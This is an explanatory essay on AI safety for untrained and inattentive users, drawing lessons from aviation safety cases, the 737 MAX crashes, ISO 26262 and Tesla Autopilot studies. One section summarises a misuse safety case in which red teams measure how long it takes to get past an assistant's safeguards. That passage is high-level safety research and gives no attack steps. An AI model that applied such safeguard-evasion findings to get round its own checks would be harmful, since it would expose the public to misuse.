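# AI safety for untrained and inattentive users

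## Safety cases, trained operators and the general public

AI safety for untrained and inattentive users spans AI research, safety engineering and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Older industries, such as airlines and power companies, make dangerous systems safe partly by selecting, training and monitoring the people who run them. AI products reach the public without any of these safeguards. The most familiar are chatbots, programs that converse in everyday language using a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained on text. Agents are AI systems that also take actions, such as buying, sending or deleting. Anyone can start using a chatbot or an agent on a phone within about a minute, while thinking about something else.

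Engineers have a lot of practice arguing that a system is safe when professionals operate it. It is much less clear how much of such an argument still holds when anyone can use the system.

### A claim, some evidence and some assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. As a small example, suppose a company that makes an office paper shredder has to convince an inspector that nobody will lose a finger. Its engineers claim that the shredder is safe enough for use in an office. As evidence, they report that a test probe the size of an adult finger never reached the blades in thousands of trials. They also list their assumptions, one of which is that only adults will use the machine.

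The safety argument depends on the setting it specifies. If someone takes the same shredder home to a family with a three-year-old, the test results are still valid, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a small child's finger is thinner than the probe. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly for the general point that nobody can argue that a system is safe without considering the context of its use. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first engineers to propose structured safety cases, give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but it looks at software only as part of a particular airplane with a particular job.

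They also describe where these arguments tend to fail. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers did not check that the software met its specification. The mistakes came earlier, when people decided which hazards the design had to address. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. If that is right, the assumptions in a safety case deserve at least as much suspicion as the test results, and assumptions about people are among the easiest to get wrong.

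Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill a great many people. British law has required them for nuclear sites since 1965. Offshore oil followed after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The railway, defence and, more recently, self-driving car industries have also adopted safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that they appeal because, under the older approach, a company could show that it had followed every design rule without ever asking whether the whole thing was safe.

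Thompson and Taylor, consultants to the offshore industry, complain of safety cases of 800 pages or more that are little use to anyone except a regulator or a safety professional. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the Ministry of Defence's safety cases and criticised their length, their language and the lack of involvement by the people who operated the aircraft. Safety cases can therefore be written with little input from operators, even when those operators are trained.

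### The cockpit and the phone

A trained operator, such as an airline pilot, is selected and taught to run a system and supervised while doing so. Consumer deployment is the release of a system, such as a chatbot, to the general public with no required training or supervision.

Military aviation shows most clearly what a trained operator contributes to a safety case, because the case has to prove that the operator is competent. In a worked example from the Military Aviation Authority, the claim "aircrew are competent" is split into three smaller claims: they are qualified, they have flown recently, and someone assesses them periodically. Each needs its own evidence, such as course reports, logbooks, and proof that instructors can teach and that supervisors check the logbooks every month. In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline are each responsible for their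 own part of the safety argument. The Authority thinks this works because commercial flying has a clearly defined, stable and well-understood context. A chatbot's context is less predictable because it depends on what each user types.

Airline pilots have to qualify before they can fly passengers, whereas a person needs only a phone to use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires first officers as well as captains to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally means being at least 23 years old with 1,500 hours of flying. Military pilots and aviation graduates can qualify for a restricted version sooner. Every pilot also needs a medical certificate and a type rating, which is a qualification for the particular model of aircraft.

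Training seems to matter more than strict entrance requirements, though. When the FAA estimated the costs and benefits of its rule, it found no identifiable reduction in accidents from the airline certificate requirement, which Congress had imposed. It expected about $577 million in safety benefits from the new training course and the type rating, which it had added itself.

Airline pilots must also keep training after they qualify. Under *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Anyone who lapses must fly again while a check pilot observes, including one takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. Under *§ 121.441*, as LegalFix reproduces it, a captain must also pass a proficiency check every 12 months and have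 completed another check or a simulator course in the past six. FLYING's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too* describes one captain's routine of two days of simulator practice every six months, in addition to medicals, online ground school and line checks. Someone can return to a chatbot after six months without any retraining or check, even though the model may well have changed.

Pilots follow written procedures and work alongside a colleague, with supervisors overseeing them both. The closest equivalent for a chatbot user is a usage policy. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free online account, in which an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected policy breaches to a member of staff. This could catch people who break the rules, but it doesn't help someone who follows them and believes a wrong answer.

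Safety also depends on learning from mistakes. On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air flight was approaching Buffalo, New York, and the crew didn't notice on their displays that its airspeed was falling. A warning device shook the controls, but the pilots responded incorrectly, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing everyone aboard and one person on the ground. Federal investigators identified what had gone wrong, Congress passed a law the following year, and that law led to the FAA's 2013 rule on pilot qualifications. The process was slow, but the lesson reached every airline in the country. By contrast, a person who acts on bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad, in which case the company doesn't learn it either.

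The last difference is the number of users. Two pilots fly a typical airliner, and the airline knows who they are. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By December 2026 the company's figure had risen to 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices may count more than once. Bloomfield and Rushby write that minor risks "may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale", and even with half as many users, a small rate of user error would add up to a great deal of harm.

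Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many critical systems have trained operators and were not engineered for use by the untrained public. Guidance on human factors "typically focuses on the trained operator", they write, while AI developers also have to consider the general public and very mixed groups of users. They base this on long experience rather than a survey, but aviation rules support it. Under *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, also in the eCFR, a manufacturer must show that cockpit equipment is safe for "qualified flightcrew members trained in their use". *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a method from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) for predicting pilots' mistakes, covers the errors of "a qualified flightcrew" when manufacturers use it for certification. These limits are sensible for an airliner, but an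 AI company can't apply the method unchanged to a chatbot used by the general public, because the method assumes trained users.

Makers of toasters and medicines have long designed for the public, and their habits are worth borrowing. But unlike a general-purpose AI system, a toaster does only one thing.

### Four people ask the same question

"The public" is too broad a category to design for. For example, four people might ask a chatbot how many painkillers an adult can safely take in a day.

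The first user is untrained. They don't know how the system fails, and they assume that a system this fluent must have looked the number up. The second is inattentive, which means that at a given moment they are not reading, checking or monitoring, whatever their skill. This user is a pharmacist who gives talks on chatbot errors but, at the end of a double shift, copies the number down without checking it. The third is vulnerable because they are fifteen and in a very bad state, and a careless answer could harm them far more than it would most people. The fourth is malicious, meaning that they intend harm. They want to poison a relative, and they are probably the most attentive reader of the four.

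A safeguard that helps one user may be useless to another. A short lesson on how LLMs make things up would help an untrained user but not a pharmacist who already knows this. A fifteen-year-old in distress needs a different kind of reply, and a request from someone planning to poison a person should be refused. A company that reports its product is "safe for users" should be able to say which of these users it means.

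A person builds expertise over years but can lose attention within an afternoon, so someone like the pharmacist can be expert and inattentive at once. People most often overlook this case because they picture expertise and carelessness as opposite ends of one scale. The FAA accepts that trained pilots make mistakes in its guidance on cockpit design, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013): "Even well trained, qualified, healthy, and alert flightcrew members make errors." The Colgan Air crew were professionals, but they missed a falling airspeed on the displays in front of them. Investigators also found that they had not kept to the "sterile cockpit" rules, which forbid conversation unrelated to the flight at critical moments. Airlines have such rules because training alone doesn't hold a person's attention. Training the whole public to use chatbots, even if it were possible, would therefore leave a large part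 of the problem in place.

AI developers have devoted much of their safety effort to malicious users. Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that the commitments AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul concentrated on extreme risks from people with bad intentions, although imperfect AI could do serious harm without anyone intending it. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch also focuses on extreme risks. They count a risk as unacceptable if, in any year, there is at least a one in ten million chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and they argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. This argument doesn't rely on the user being competent, which is a strength, but it covers only catastrophes and leaves out harms such as one person taking the wrong dose.

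### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers follow a rule here called the order of controls. They first try to remove a hazard by design, then guard against it, and warn about it last. The shredder's maker can remove the hazard by setting the blades far enough behind a narrow slot that no finger, even a toddler's, can reach them. If that is impossible, the maker can add a guard, such as a switch that cuts the motor when someone lifts the lid. The sticker with a crossed-out hand is the warning.

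The remedies are ordered by how much each depends on the user. A narrow slot protects someone who is drunk, three years old or on the telephone. The sticker protects only a person who sees it, understands it, believes it and still remembers it when the machine has jammed and a visitor is at the door. Guards fall between the two and create problems of their own. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, the best remedy is to remove anything that could burn or start a fire. An extinguishing system is the fallback, but its failure is then another hazard to analyse.

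Warnings and instructions work much better for airline crews than for the public, because airlines train their crews to follow them and test whether they remember. Nobody does this for the owner of a shredder or the user of a chatbot. So when a system moves from professionals to the public, warnings, already the lowest-ranked remedy, lose most of what made them effective, and the maker has to rely more on design and guards. This is difficult with LLMs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers cannot yet understand in detail how a learned model works, and that testing it from the outside gives very low confidence. They recommend surrounding the model with separate, well-proven guards, though a company in a hurry may be tempted to print a warning instead.

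The maker also has to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, even when a warning forbids it. This is use the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The shredder's manual forbids clearing a jam by hand while the machine is plugged in, but anybody who has worked in an office knows that somebody will do it. Aviation has a narrower version of the idea. Under the eCFR rule on cockpit equipment, manufacturers must, as far as practicable, help crews manage errors that can be "reasonably expected in service", but they may leave out malicious and reckless acts. That exclusion is easier to defend when an airline can ground a reckless pilot, and a chatbot company has no comparable organisation supervising its users. The company can write in its terms that nobody should rely on the product for medical advice, but it can also predict with near certainty that millions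 of people will ask about their medicines anyway, so its safety case has to cover those questions.

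## How a safety argument depends on its user

If millions of people are going to ask a chatbot about their medicines, its maker needs a rough idea of how many will come to harm. A short formula gives one:

harm rate = rate of dangerous errors × (1 − user catch rate) × chance that an uncaught error does harm

The user catch rate is the share of a system's dangerous errors that its user notices and corrects in time. A developer can estimate the error rate by testing the model alone, but the catch rate depends on users the developer doesn't know.

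Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000, or 10,000 a day. Pharmacists who look up every dose might catch 95% of the errors and miss 500. Members of the public who catch 20% would miss 8,000. If one uncaught error in 100 hurts somebody, the chatbot injures 5 people a day when pharmacists use it and 80 when the public does. These figures are invented, and the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the users. To get injuries among the public down to 5 a day by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate to one in 16,000.

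An average can hide this gap. If each group receives half the answers, 94% of the uncaught errors reach the careless group, even though the average catch rate of 57.5% sounds tolerable.

### When the system improves and people relax

A developer who changes one factor in the formula can change another, because people check less when a system seems reliable. Suppose users catch 60% of those 10,000 errors, so that 4,000 get through. If the developer then halves the errors to 5,000, and users relax so much that their catch rate falls to 20%, 4,000 errors still get through.

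If a developer divides the error rate by some number, the benefit is gone once the share of errors that users miss is multiplied by the same number. A small lapse by careful users can therefore cancel a large improvement. The pharmacists miss 5% of errors, so a slip to missing 10% cancels a halving of the error rate. If the developer made the system ten times better and the pharmacists stopped checking altogether, 1,000 errors would get through each day, twice as many as before. The public in the first example were hardly checking to begin with, so they can't cancel a halving of the error rate. Even if they stopped checking completely, uncaught errors would still fall from 8,000 to 5,000.

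The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, where engineers had automated normal operation and left a person to watch the plant and take over when something went wrong. As the automation improves, this person gets less practice, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time an emergency happens. An emergency calls for more skill than usual, as well as knowledge of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do so.

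Citing Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This is slightly overstated, since people in vigilance experiments tend to miss more signals as time passes but don't miss all of them. She also thought that operators would not monitor a machine effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

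For a chatbot, a long run of good answers probably matters more than the half-hour limit, because reading an answer takes seconds. Someone who supervises an agent through an afternoon of bookings is more like the plant operator. If a chatbot makes one dangerous error per 1,000 answers, a person who asks it ten questions a day will get one about every 100 days, and would have to check 999 sound answers to catch it. Giving up on checking is fairly reasonable for any one person, even though the total harm across millions of people may be large.

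Bainbridge's most serious problem remains even if the operator tries harder. A company installs an automatic system because the system does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the point to unskilled people, who can't really monitor automation because they wouldn't know what to look for. People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know it, which puts them in the same position. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but an LLM can state a wrong dose as confidently as a right one.

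In her paper, she argues from other people's studies and gives no figure for how far a catch rate falls, so the drop from 60% to 20% is only an illustration. She does conclude that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, but consumer products usually come with no training for their users.

### How car engineers grade the driver

Car makers already have a way to account for the user in a safety calculation. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list what could go wrong, such as steering that pulls to one side. They grade how badly people would be hurt and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. They also grade controllability, the ability of the driver or other people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time.

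The standard attaches percentages to these grades. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the figure for class C2, in which 90% or more of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. The threshold for C1 is 99%, and anything below 90% is C3. C0 covers faults that are controllable in general.

Engineers combine the three grades in a look-up table to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. For a fault that could kill people in a common driving situation, the table gives these results:

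| Controllability | People who can usually avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

If a driver can deal with the fault, the manufacturer can therefore engineer the system to a safety level up to two levels lower. The target for dangerous random hardware failures, for instance, is ten times stricter at level D than at level B.

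A safety argument that relies on the driver works only if the driver is paying attention. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), working with the US road safety regulator, analysed a system that keeps a car in its lane. It can be used for partial driving automation, in which a system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The researchers graded the system's hazards once for an engaged driver and again for one who had stopped paying attention, which they treated as foreseeable misuse. With the inattentive driver, four of the five hazards rose from level B to level D. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was already at D.

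Whether the driver is expected to pay attention affects the design of the whole car. If the driver is attentive, the power steering can respond to a fault by switching off its assistance in a controlled way and leaving them to steer. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car may need a backup that keeps it in its lane until the driver is ready to steer, perhaps by braking individual wheels.

Brewer and colleagues had good reasons to doubt that drivers stay attentive. In simulator studies they reviewed, less than an hour of automated driving delayed people's braking by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, a car travels an extra 24 to 45 metres in that time. Other studies suggested that drivers need around ten seconds to refocus on the road. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a separate experiment on failures that give no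 warning, found that drivers took over later when they also had a listening task. Its model estimated at least about a one in 100 chance that a driver would leave the road before taking over, so a safety argument that assumes drivers catch 99% of failures in time would have almost no margin.

Engineers often assign a class by judgement, so the percentages are less exact than they look. Electronic Design says that engineers must make many assumptions even with the standard's examples, and *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* says that they tend to neglect human error. AI developers could still copy the way the method treats low percentages. If drivers avoid harm less than 90% of the time, engineers have to meet the strictest requirements, whether the figure is 80% or zero. A chatbot whose users catch 20% of its errors would fall far below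 that threshold.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading a driverless car's own ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time. It also proposes recording the gap between the fallback ability that designers claim and what tests support in a particular setting. A chatbot company could likewise record the gap between the catch rate it assumes and the one it measures.

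### The pilots Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX crashes, discussed earlier, each involved a single faulty sensor. The designers had also made an assumption about the pilots that proved wrong, even though the pilots were trained.

The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, the software pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

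The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed how Boeing had judged the danger. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and immediately correct it with the normal controls. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure and cut the power to the tail motor with two switches. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and that classification set the safety requirements for the design. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

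Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the engineers simulated only the movement of the tail surface and left out the broken sensor that might cause it. The pilots therefore didn't get the other alarms that a broken sensor sets off.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight took off from Jakarta with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The flight-control software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it until their last few attempts fell short, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

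On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced similar alarms. They discussed the two switches and apparently used them. But the nose was still pointing down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that shortly before the crash the switches were on again and the software pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. The FAA had ordered an expanded version of the emergency procedure for the flight manual four months earlier, so better instructions were not enough.

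A different crew faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They worked out that the aircraft was moving its own nose, used the switches and landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews catch the fault, but they are enough to show that Boeing shouldn't have assumed they always would.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots, and it made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with every possible alarm in mind and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners, to alert foreign regulators, and to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The last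 two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit tools that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then to require manufacturers to install them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, but aviation kept relying on the pilot's response for 16 more years without a good way to check it.

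### A malicious user and a careless one

AI developers have begun to write safety cases that describe a user, usually one who intends harm. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, imagine a lone novice with less than $30,000 who wants an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. They set out to show that the assistant's safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

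Their argument depends on time. The developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It adds extra time for every account that they would have lost to a ban. These delays go into a formula for the expected damage per year:

expected damage = number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success

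Suppose a novice needs 10 days of work with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, he needs 40 days for the same chance, and many novices would give up before then. The developer compares this result with what would happen without the assistant, and counts the difference as the risk the assistant adds.

After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer promises to fix the assistant or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the threshold. In one simulation, a new attack defeated all the safeguards, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response would have been fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they state their assumptions explicitly enough for a critic to challenge them one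 at a time.

Very little of this transfers to a careless user. A careless user isn't trying to get past safeguards, so measures that delay attackers don't protect this user. One wrong answer about a dose can cause harm within an hour, so a one-month response is much too slow. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

The choice of testers has to be reversed as well. A red team should be more capable than real attackers, so that its results overstate the danger. In a case about careless users, the cautious choice is to recruit people who are less careful than real users. Company employees who know they are taking part in a safety test are about the worst possible sample. The developer would also have to measure catch rates separately for different kinds of error, follow people for long enough that they relax, and measure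 again whenever the model improves. (How many people this takes is a statistical question for later.)

A simpler option may be to assume that users catch nothing. In the example at the start, this raises the estimate for the public from 80 injuries a day to 100, a small increase that is worth accepting because the argument no longer depends on anyone's attention. For the pharmacists, the estimate would rise from 5 to 100, so a maker of professional tools has good reason to measure what its users catch. A maker of consumer products has little reason to do so, unless it believes the public is far more careful than the example assumes.

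Safety engineers at the University of York agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that safety work concentrates too much on malicious users. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case should cover the whole system in the setting where people use it, and they count both clinicians and the general public among its users. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that AI developers tend to write their safety cases after they have built the system. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Habli co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. But the complaint about late safety cases seems right, particularly for careless users, because it is easiest to design for them before the product exists.

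### Who the law expects to be careful

Courts and legislators have had to decide how far a maker may rely on its customers. In the United States, state law mostly governs this, and the American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of that law. Under the 1965 version, a seller who gave a warning could reasonably assume that people would read and heed it. The 1998 version, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, nearly reverses this. A warning that leaves a significant risk is no substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

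The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in 1998, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a label on the tyre warning against it, and the tyre exploded. He won because a safer design was available and competitors were already using it. Not every state follows the principle in the same form, and courts have only begun to decide when AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed.

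The duties on instructions and human oversight in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The provider must supply clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes helping them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The provider must also take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse and follow the order of controls, reducing risks by design as far as is technically feasible. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

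This arrangement is sensible for a bank or a hospital but much less useful to a person at home, because the Act's duties on users don't cover personal, non-professional activity, and an ordinary conversation with a general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

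The EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more to the person at home. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Until then, the 1985 rules still apply.

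### The case for expecting more of users

Many people will feel that this lets users off too lightly, because an adult who has read that a chatbot makes mistakes, and who takes a dose it suggests without looking at the packet, has made a choice. The law partly supports this view, since courts in much of the United States and Europe can reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

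Safeguards also take up users' time. If a company added a five-second confirmation to all 10 million answers in the example, its users would spend nearly 14,000 hours a day on it, and most of that time would come from people who wouldn't have made the mistake. A chatbot that refuses every question about doses would be even worse for a nurse who needs the answer. And if people are less careful when they feel protected, safeguards will lose some of their benefit.

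I think the argument about user responsibility is mostly correct but settles less than it seems to. Whether a user deserves blame affects who should pay afterwards, but not how many errors get through. A company that expects 8,000 errors a day has to plan for them, even if it thinks its customers are foolish. The argument is also weaker when an error hurts someone other than the user, such as a child whose parent measured the dose.

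The argument about burden is stronger, but it depends heavily on the safeguard. If only 1% of answers concern something dangerous and the company can identify them, requiring the same confirmation for only those answers takes about 140 hours a day instead of 14,000. Some safeguards take no time. A chatbot that looks up doses in a verified table, instead of relying on the model's training data, protects the tired pharmacist without slowing down the alert one.

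## What drivers do with partial automation

The catch rates in the pharmacist example were invented. Driving offers better evidence, because many cars record what the driver was doing before a crash and investigators can read the recordings. Unlike chatbot users, drivers have passed a test, can often see the danger coming, and may be hurt if they miss it. If drivers still stop watching, a chatbot company has little reason to assume its users will be more careful.

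### How a car checks on its driver

Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist are partial driving automation systems. Each combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down behind a slower car, with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. They can manage long stretches of highway, but eventually encounter something they can't handle, such as a car stopped in the lane ahead. The driver then has to notice and brake.

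Cars cannot measure a driver's attention directly, so carmakers rely on proxies. Some systems use a torque sensor, which registers twisting force on the steering wheel. This is a crude proxy, because the sensor may miss a hand lying still on the wheel but will register a knee pushing against it. Other systems use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. This is better evidence of attention, though drivers can look at the road while thinking about something else.

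If the sensor finds no sign that the driver is engaged, a series of alerts begins. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on torque alone:

1. A small picture of grey hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. There is no sound. This stage can last about 15 seconds.
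2. The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds.
3. Two short tones sound.
4. A large picture of red hands appears, the tone becomes continuous and the car slows down. The driver also loses Autopilot for the rest of the trip, a penalty known as a lockout.

The driver can stop the sequence of warnings early by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk. Carmakers tend to start with a gentle warning because a sudden alarm is annoying and may startle someone into swerving.

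### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating Autopilot after a number of Teslas crashed at emergency scenes. By the time it closed the case on 25 April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to its closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators set aside 489 of these, leaving 467. They excluded crashes when there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the questions under investigation.

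In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, an obstacle or a person in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes. Investigators studied 143 of them in detail, and in 109 they had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
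|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car travelling at 67 miles per hour covers about 150 metres in that time, which is usually enough room to brake or change lanes. But in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. In 78%, the driver steered just as late or not at all.

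In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed fatally crashed into the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path near Warrenton, Virginia. Four months earlier, another Model Y had hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the truck, and could have avoided hitting the child or at least reduced the harm.

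The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so the car's monitoring system registered them as engaged.

The 82% covers only crashes, so it doesn't measure how often Autopilot drivers miss hazards. Drivers who looked up and braked in time had no crash to investigate, and nobody knows how many of them there were. Gaps in Tesla's crash data also left NHTSA unsure how often cars crash with Autopilot on. In 93% of the crashes with timing data, the hazard was visible for at least two seconds, so most of these crashes can't easily be blamed on how fast events unfolded. Many of the drivers could have avoided harm if they had been looking.

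NHTSA blamed a mismatch in Tesla's design, which paired weak driver monitoring with a system that was easy to switch on, did a lot of the driving and kept working in conditions that Tesla itself advised against. In 145 crashes, the car left the road where there was little grip, such as on wet pavement.

Autopilot also discouraged drivers from sharing the steering. If the driver tried to adjust the steering, the wheel resisted and the automatic steering switched off. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed on their own. In 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. Drivers respond to the attention reminder by turning the wheel slightly, but turning it too hard switches off the automatic steering.

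The agency also objected to the product's name. "Autopilot" suggests the driver isn't in control, whereas other makers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA didn't measure how much the name affects behaviour, so this is the least certain part of its explanation, and a capable system with weak monitoring would be dangerous under any name.

NHTSA found that the drivers' "foreseeable misuse" played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked.

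### What drivers learn in a month

To study ordinary driving rather than crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed the volunteers driving.

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and gave each a Tesla Model 3. Each person received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of practice on the road, which is probably more training than most buyers get.

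The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention reminders, or about one every three miles. Most reminders ended at the silent first stage, which lasted about three seconds on average. Another 72 continued past that stage, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

As drivers gained experience between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers had learned roughly how long they could ignore the reminders before the alerts escalated. In the seconds around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, such as using their phones.

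Drivers were paying less attention, even though they were responding faster and being locked out less. A company that tracked only the serious alerts could have concluded that drivers were learning to use the product safely.

The torque sensor made the lesson easier to learn because it measured something only loosely related to attention. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands. In 126 cases, drivers silenced the alert with a knee or another body part.

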